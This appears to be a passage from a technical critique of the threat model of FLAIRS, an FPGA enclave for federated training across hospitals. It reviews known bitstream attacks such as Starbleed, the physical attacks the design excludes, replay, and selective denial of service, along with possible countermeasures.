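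Flaws in how the chip loads its configuration may be more serious. In 2020, researchers disclosed Starbleed, an attack that decrypted bitstreams for Xilinx's 7-series chips by misusing the chips' own decryption hardware. Xilinx couldn't repair chips it had already sold, because the flaw was in the silicon. FLAIRS uses a newer family of chips, but *Silicon Heist* shows that the internal configuration port can still be used to bypass cloud providers' defences. ShEF and Salus are especially vulnerable to such flaws because both put a secret key in the bitstream.

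Designers can counter these attacks by using chips that authenticate a bitstream before acting on it, and by disabling readback of the loaded configuration. Salus depends on readback being disabled. The circuit could also generate its keys after it starts, so that the bitstream contains no secrets, but clients would then need another way to verify the circuit.

### What FLAIRS excludes

Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks, including interposers and any probe attached to the board. This excludes the cheapest known way for operators to defeat an enclave on their own premises. Attacks that exploit power consumption are harder to classify, because they use a physical signal but may need only a circuit on the same chip.

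The FLAIRS threat model otherwise allows any attack through software, which appears to include replaying rounds, observing memory accesses and exploiting flaws in how the chip loads its configuration. FLAIRS would therefore need to protect its scheduler against replay, for example with one of the methods above, to meet this threat model.

The last attack they exclude is denial of service, on the grounds that clients would notice it. This is reasonable if the operator stops training altogether. But if the operator blocks three of ten hospitals' updates and finishes the round with the other seven, all ten still receive a new global model. To notice, the three blocked hospitals would need a signed list of the updates the enclave used, and their software would have to check it before the next round.
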